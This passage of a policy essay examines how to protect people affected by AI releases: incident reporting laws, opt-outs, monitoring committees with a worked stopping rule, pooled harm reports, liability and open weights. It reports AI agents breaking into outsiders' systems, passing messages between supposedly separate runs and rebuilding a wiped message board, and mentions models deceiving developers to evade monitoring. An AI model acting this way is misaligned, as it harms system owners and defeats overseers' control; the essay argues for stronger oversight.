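Whoever can refuse a release will attract pressure from companies that want approval. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* lists lobbying, campaign contributions and lawsuits among the ways powerful interests influence government. AI companies can afford all of these, and a regulator may also come to depend on them for staff and technical knowledge. Publishing the reasons for decisions, appointing officials for fixed terms and limiting their moves into industry jobs can reduce the risk of capture. A developer has an even stronger interest in approval than a captured regulator would, so this risk is a poor reason to leave the decision to the developer. It is a better reason to oppose a federal law that removes every state's power to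 act.

Delays can lead to deaths. Rosen complains in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that Oxitec's technology has spent 15 years in "regulatory limbo", while US dengue cases rose from an average of 830 a year over the previous decade to almost 4,000 in 2024. Adalja (2026) reports in *The Mosquito Man Was Right* that three Florida counties declared emergencies over dengue in September 2026. Nobody knows how many infections an earlier approval would have prevented, because the Florida trial was too small to test that. Little of the delay was due to the ballot. Oxitec had applied in 2010, six years before the vote, and the board acted on the result within the month. Federal reviews, which passed from one agency to another, took much longer. An AI law could avoid similar delays by naming one agency, setting deadlines and letting vetted defenders use a model while the review continues.

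Regulators will have to keep some evidence secret, such as instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. But too much secrecy can create distrust, as it did in the data-center disputes. Gradient Flow reports that non-disclosure agreements sometimes prevented local officials from revealing the developer's name or expected electricity demand. Rumours spread, and many residents concluded that the council had made a secret deal. A regulator could let cleared members examine all the evidence and still publish the question it considered, its decision, any dissent and the main reasons. The public would have to trust people who had seen more evidence than it had, which is more reasonable if the developer neither appoints nor pays them.

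The last objection is that ordinary people do not know enough. Goodman thought that Key Haven's voters had received bad information about the trial's safety, according to KFF Health News. At the 2020 meeting, one speaker did not want the general public to decide because some would vote out of fear. Both may have been right about some voters, and specialists, rather than a ballot, should determine whether a gene is dangerous or how often a safeguard fails. But one organizer of the opposition was glad that Key Haven's residents had used their right not to be guinea pigs, and no safety study could have shown that they lacked that right. Many of the data-center organizers whom Gradient Flow describes understood the difference between cooling systems and still thought the project was a bad deal. Experts can estimate how likely a clinic is to be attacked after a release, but the clinic's staff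 and patients are entitled to a say in whether it should have to bear that risk for other people's benefit.

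## What protects people after a release they did not agree to?

An AI release will affect some people who would have refused it, no matter who authorizes it. Patients in an emergency trial are in a similar position, and the rule in the eCFR still protects them after enrolment through notice, a right to leave and independent monitoring. An AI release needs its own versions of these protections.

### Who hears about an incident?

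In the United States, a company whose model does something dangerous has no general duty to tell anyone. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, point to data-breach laws, which all 50 states have, as the main source of a duty to notify individuals. These laws apply only when certain kinds of personal information get out. The agent in the Medicare breach reached only aggregated statistics, so these laws would not have required anyone to be notified.

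New AI laws in California and New York set deadlines for reporting incidents to officials, but neither law requires anyone to tell the owner of a computer that an agent has entered it. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The RAISE Act's reporting section, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

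The owner can't easily find out later either, because both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will share them with legislators and the governor, but even these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Each state will also produce a yearly summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the summaries will be anonymized, so a clinic could not tell whether it was one of the cases.

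Officials will not hear of most incidents because the definition is narrow. In California, an incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a model escaped control or someone stole or tampered with its weights. It also counts if a catastrophe occurs, meaning a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout had clearly met it by the end of November.

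If the Medicare breach had qualified, the deadlines would have helped. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed around 15 August and California's 15-day deadline around 27 August. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. But a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and 12 August.

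The EU's AI Act also directs reports to officials. It requires that the AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, be informed "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI reported to the office after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation, though Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report.

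Telling officials before the public makes sense, because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the system's owner has to make the repair, so a better law would give the owner the same 72 hours' notice as the regulator, through a security contact rather than a public inbox. If the developer could not identify the owners, it could publish the dates and the type of system so operators could search their own records.

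### What can a non-user opt out of?

People have the best chance of opting out when an identifiable institution has chosen to use AI. A job applicant can ask the employer to have a person read the application, and EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Such opt-outs would benefit from the emergency exception's condition that leaving carry no penalty, because the right to ask for a human reader is of little use if asking sends an applicant to the back of a three-month queue.

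Owners of websites and public software can partly opt out. A site can publish a file asking automated visitors to stay away, but an agent willing to break in will ignore it. Developers could instead keep a shared register of systems that their agents may not contact, and block those connections. Like the opt-out bracelets in emergency trials, the register would protect only people who had signed up, and a village clinic probably would not have done so.

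Developers could bar agents from the riskiest actions by default. An agent could still read any public page, but it could log in, change files or press a stranger to accept code only where the operator had agreed to deal with agents. This would make agents less useful, but like ordinary consent, it would protect people who do nothing. It would have protected the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pestered.

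People cannot individually opt out of other effects, such as a general loss of trust in recordings. The only way out is for someone to withdraw the model for everybody, and whoever does so has to know when to do it.

### What would a monitoring committee need?

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, notes that the agency's rules require such a committee only for trials under the emergency exception. The committee is often the only group that can compare results between patients who got the drug and patients who did not.

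The comparison matters more for some harms than for others. A single case of some reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin disease, can implicate a drug. But older patients have heart attacks even without the drug, so the committee has to compare how many occur in each group. The same is true of AI harms. A log of an agent entering a hospital's server is enough to identify the cause of that break-in, but a rise in break-ins across the country is not enough to show that agents caused it.

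An AI committee would need the kinds of information listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026): how companies build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. Hospitals, insurers and the police would hold much of the evidence on effects, so access to the developer's records would not be enough.

The committee also needs the authority to order a search, because evidence of an incident can exist in a company's records before anyone looks for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth.

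*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which models AI monitoring on drug safety, recommends separate baselines for different groups of users, because longer chatbot sessions may be harmless in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. It also recommends prioritizing incidents by their severity rather than their raw number, and using evaluators who do not depend financially on the companies they monitor.

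### A stopping rule for a staged release

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as a stopping rule that people wrote while they were calm. A developer could agree on a similar rule with a committee before a release. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a developer first offers an agent to 1,000 customers, who will run a million long tasks with it. The developer promises no more than two break-ins to outsiders' systems per million tasks. The committee wants to catch a model that is three times as bad, with six. If break-ins happen independently and average *m* per million tasks, the chance of exactly *k* of them is

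e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The two sides agree on the rule in the table, which also gives the chance of each outcome.

| Break-ins in the first million tasks | What the developer must do | Chance if the true average is 2 | Chance if the true average is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | May move to a larger stage | 67.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 or 4 | Stay at this size while the committee gathers more data | 27.1% | 22.3% |
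| 5 or more | Withdraw the agent at the fifth break-in | 5.3% | 71.5% |

Under this rule, a model that keeps the developer's promise still has about a one in three chance of being delayed or withdrawn. The developer would prefer to expand unless the committee could prove harm, but that rule would let the worse model through 28.5% of the time instead of 6.2%. The stricter rule is fairer because the people whose systems are at risk never agreed to be part of the test, so the developer should wait when the evidence is unclear.

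The rule works only if someone notices the break-ins. If half go undetected, a model that causes six will appear to cause three on average, and its chance of moving to a larger stage rises from 6.2% to 42.3%. Break-ins also may not be independent. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, agents passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, so a trick that worked once could spread. The committee should therefore add a rule based on severity, so that, for example, a single break-in that interrupts hospital care could stop the release.

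A trial's monitoring committee can only make recommendations, but the FDA can halt the trial if the sponsor ignores good advice. No agency can reliably do the same for AI, so a licence or contract should require the developer to act when the threshold for stopping is reached, and to rehearse the stop beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Restarting also needs a check. After OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using and resumed the tests, the agents built a new one within days.

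### Reports from the public

A committee will miss harms that leave no trace in anyone's records. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes a way to collect reports of them. An organization first decides which AI system to cover and who may report. The organization may be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or a nonprofit. It can accept reports from non-users, such as patients whose doctors use AI to write up appointments.

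People then report their experiences, and the organization pools the reports as they arrive. If it suspects a certain harm, it can run a statistical test after each new report. If it does not know what to look for, it can group similar descriptions to find patterns. When the pooled reports show a certain pattern, the organization acts. A developer might return to an earlier version of the model, a hospital might change its guidelines, and a nonprofit might go to the press or to court.

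In one hypothetical case, a nonprofit collects reports from people who applied for a loan at a bank. A single refusal proves little, but if financially healthy Black applicants report refusals at a higher rate than others, the nonprofit has initial evidence for a discrimination case.

Reports of harm get much of their influence from being pooled. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained online that an update endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after release. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter worked as a crude form of pooling by showing how many people had the same problem. Reddit accounts of users developing "spiritual delusions" were not pooled in this way, and OpenAI took no comparable step, though that problem was probably also harder to fix.

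Dai and colleagues also argue by analogy with democracy, where a government needs its citizens' consent for as long as it holds power, and citizens must be able to revoke that consent. Most attempts at "democratic AI" ask for the public's views while a company is developing a model. By this analogy, people also need a way to object together after the model's release, and their objections must be able to affect what happens next.

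The argument is right about consent, but filing a report does not revoke it. Voters can remove a government, but people who report harms cannot stop a model unless someone who controls it decides to act. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may ignore the results. Mozilla pooled reports from YouTube viewers and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, but YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response. Affected non-users also have no consent to revoke, since they never gave any. Reporting would give them something close to a right of refusal only if reaching the trigger obliged the developer to act, as the fifth break-in does in the stopping rule.

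### What vaccine reports can and cannot show

The closest working model is VAERS, the US system that collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Officials look for conditions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. When COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysis of VAERS reports only later helped show that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that separating the reports by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner.

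Systems that collect reports of harm also produce false signals. Suppose ten million people receive a vaccine, and one in 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack in the following month anyway. About 1,000 people will have heart attacks that the vaccine did not cause, and some families will report them. Officials therefore compare the reports with the usual rate of heart attacks. For many AI harms, nobody knows the usual rate, and news coverage or an organized campaign can quickly multiply the reports.

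Under-reporting is the opposite error, and it is probably a bigger problem with AI than with vaccines. People who fall ill after a vaccination know they were vaccinated, but a clinic whose files have been locked by a criminal seldom knows whether the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. A lack of reports from non-users is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe.

Developers could make their agents traceable, for example by building identifiable patterns into the agents' output. Investigators could also examine a random sample of incidents, whether or not anyone had blamed AI. If they found that a model had played a part in 20 of 200 attacks, and only four of those 20 victims had reported it, they could estimate that the true number of such attacks was about five times the reported number.

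New York will accept reports from the public, but the office that receives them does not have to read them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) add that the law gives some organizations an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for describing AI incidents. They recommend making reports easier to file and collecting them from everyone involved in deploying a model, not only its developer.

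### Why compensation is not permission

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm. In US negligence law, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court could likewise compare the price of a safeguard with a clinic's losses. A nuclear operator is liable even for damage that third parties cause, if its security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should be liable for misuse in a similar way.

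The law has large gaps. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The main US law on computer crime requires proof of intent, so Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when AI agents break into systems on their own. A clinic that sued would have to show which model the attacker had used. A compensation fund funded by a levy on developers could spare victims from proving fault, as a US fund does for injuries from certain vaccines. They would still have to show that AI played a part, unless the fund presumed it for certain kinds of attack.

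A legal cap on liability leaves some of the risk with the victims. The United States caps nuclear liability at the maximum insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can expect quick payment, but an accident may cost far more than the cap. If the cap were $15 billion and the damage $50 billion, someone other than the industry would bear the remaining $35 billion.

Even full compensation leaves the choice with the company that pays. Suppose a release will earn $2 billion and cause clinics $200 million of harm. A developer that has to pay for all of the harm still gains $1.8 billion by going ahead, whatever the clinics want. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking and leaves the full rental price on the doorstep has also covered the loss without getting permission. Endörfer argues that compensation can answer an injured person's complaint. This is convincing for the injury, but the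 person can still complain that nobody asked them. A developer should pay even when a legitimate body has authorized the release, because agreeing that a country may run a risk does not mean agreeing that one clinic should bear the whole cost.

By the six tests, these protections compare as follows.

| Protection | Reach | Accurate information | Timing | Power | Accountability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
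| State incident reports | Officials | Detailed for officials, anonymized for others | After discovery | None for those affected | Fines for failing to report | None |
| Opt-outs | People who know of them | Depends on notice | Before or during exposure | Real, but only over one's own exposure | Needs someone to enforce it | Ends future contact |
| Committee with binding stops | Anyone whose harm is on record | Good, if it sees confidential data | After the first harms | Strong at the threshold | Public recommendations | Good for hosted models |
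| Aggregated reports | People who can tell what affected them | First-hand but noisy | After many harms | None unless the trigger binds | Depends on who runs it | Can prompt a rollback |
| Compensation | People who can prove their case | Courts can demand documents | Last | None over the release | Courts or a fund | Money only |

Apart from some opt-outs, all of these protections take effect only after someone has been harmed. Relying on them is easier to defend if the developer can still withdraw the model.

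### When nobody can take the model back

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these protections. It cannot withdraw the copies, and Matias and Zhang point out that it also has trouble observing what goes wrong. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from device to device. If someone released such a worm, no company could switch off the model behind it.

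Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand. Under the invented stopping rule, the worse model has a 6.2% chance of passing the first stage. If it then has to pass a second stage just like the first, its chance of passing both is 0.062², or about 0.4%. Once the weights are public, there is no second stage, so any mistake at the first stage is permanent.

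A developer could reduce the danger by running the model as a hosted service for some months, under a stopping rule, before publishing the weights. But a good record during that period would partly reflect the developer's safeguards, which anyone with the weights can train away. Outside testers would therefore have to examine the model without those safeguards. They should also allow for better tools, because people will keep finding new uses for the same weights for years.

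Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it and lets hospitals run it without sending records to a company. It also prevents a government order from cutting off every user at once, as one did with Fable 5. These are good reasons to publish many models. But if a model can break into hospital computer systems, they do not justify publishing it before an independent body has had the chance to refuse. A developer who is refused can return with better evidence, but no one can recall the weights once they are published.

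Theft can also make a release irreversible. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Unless another part of the definition applies, a developer therefore has no duty under the law to report the theft of even its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights within 24 hours.
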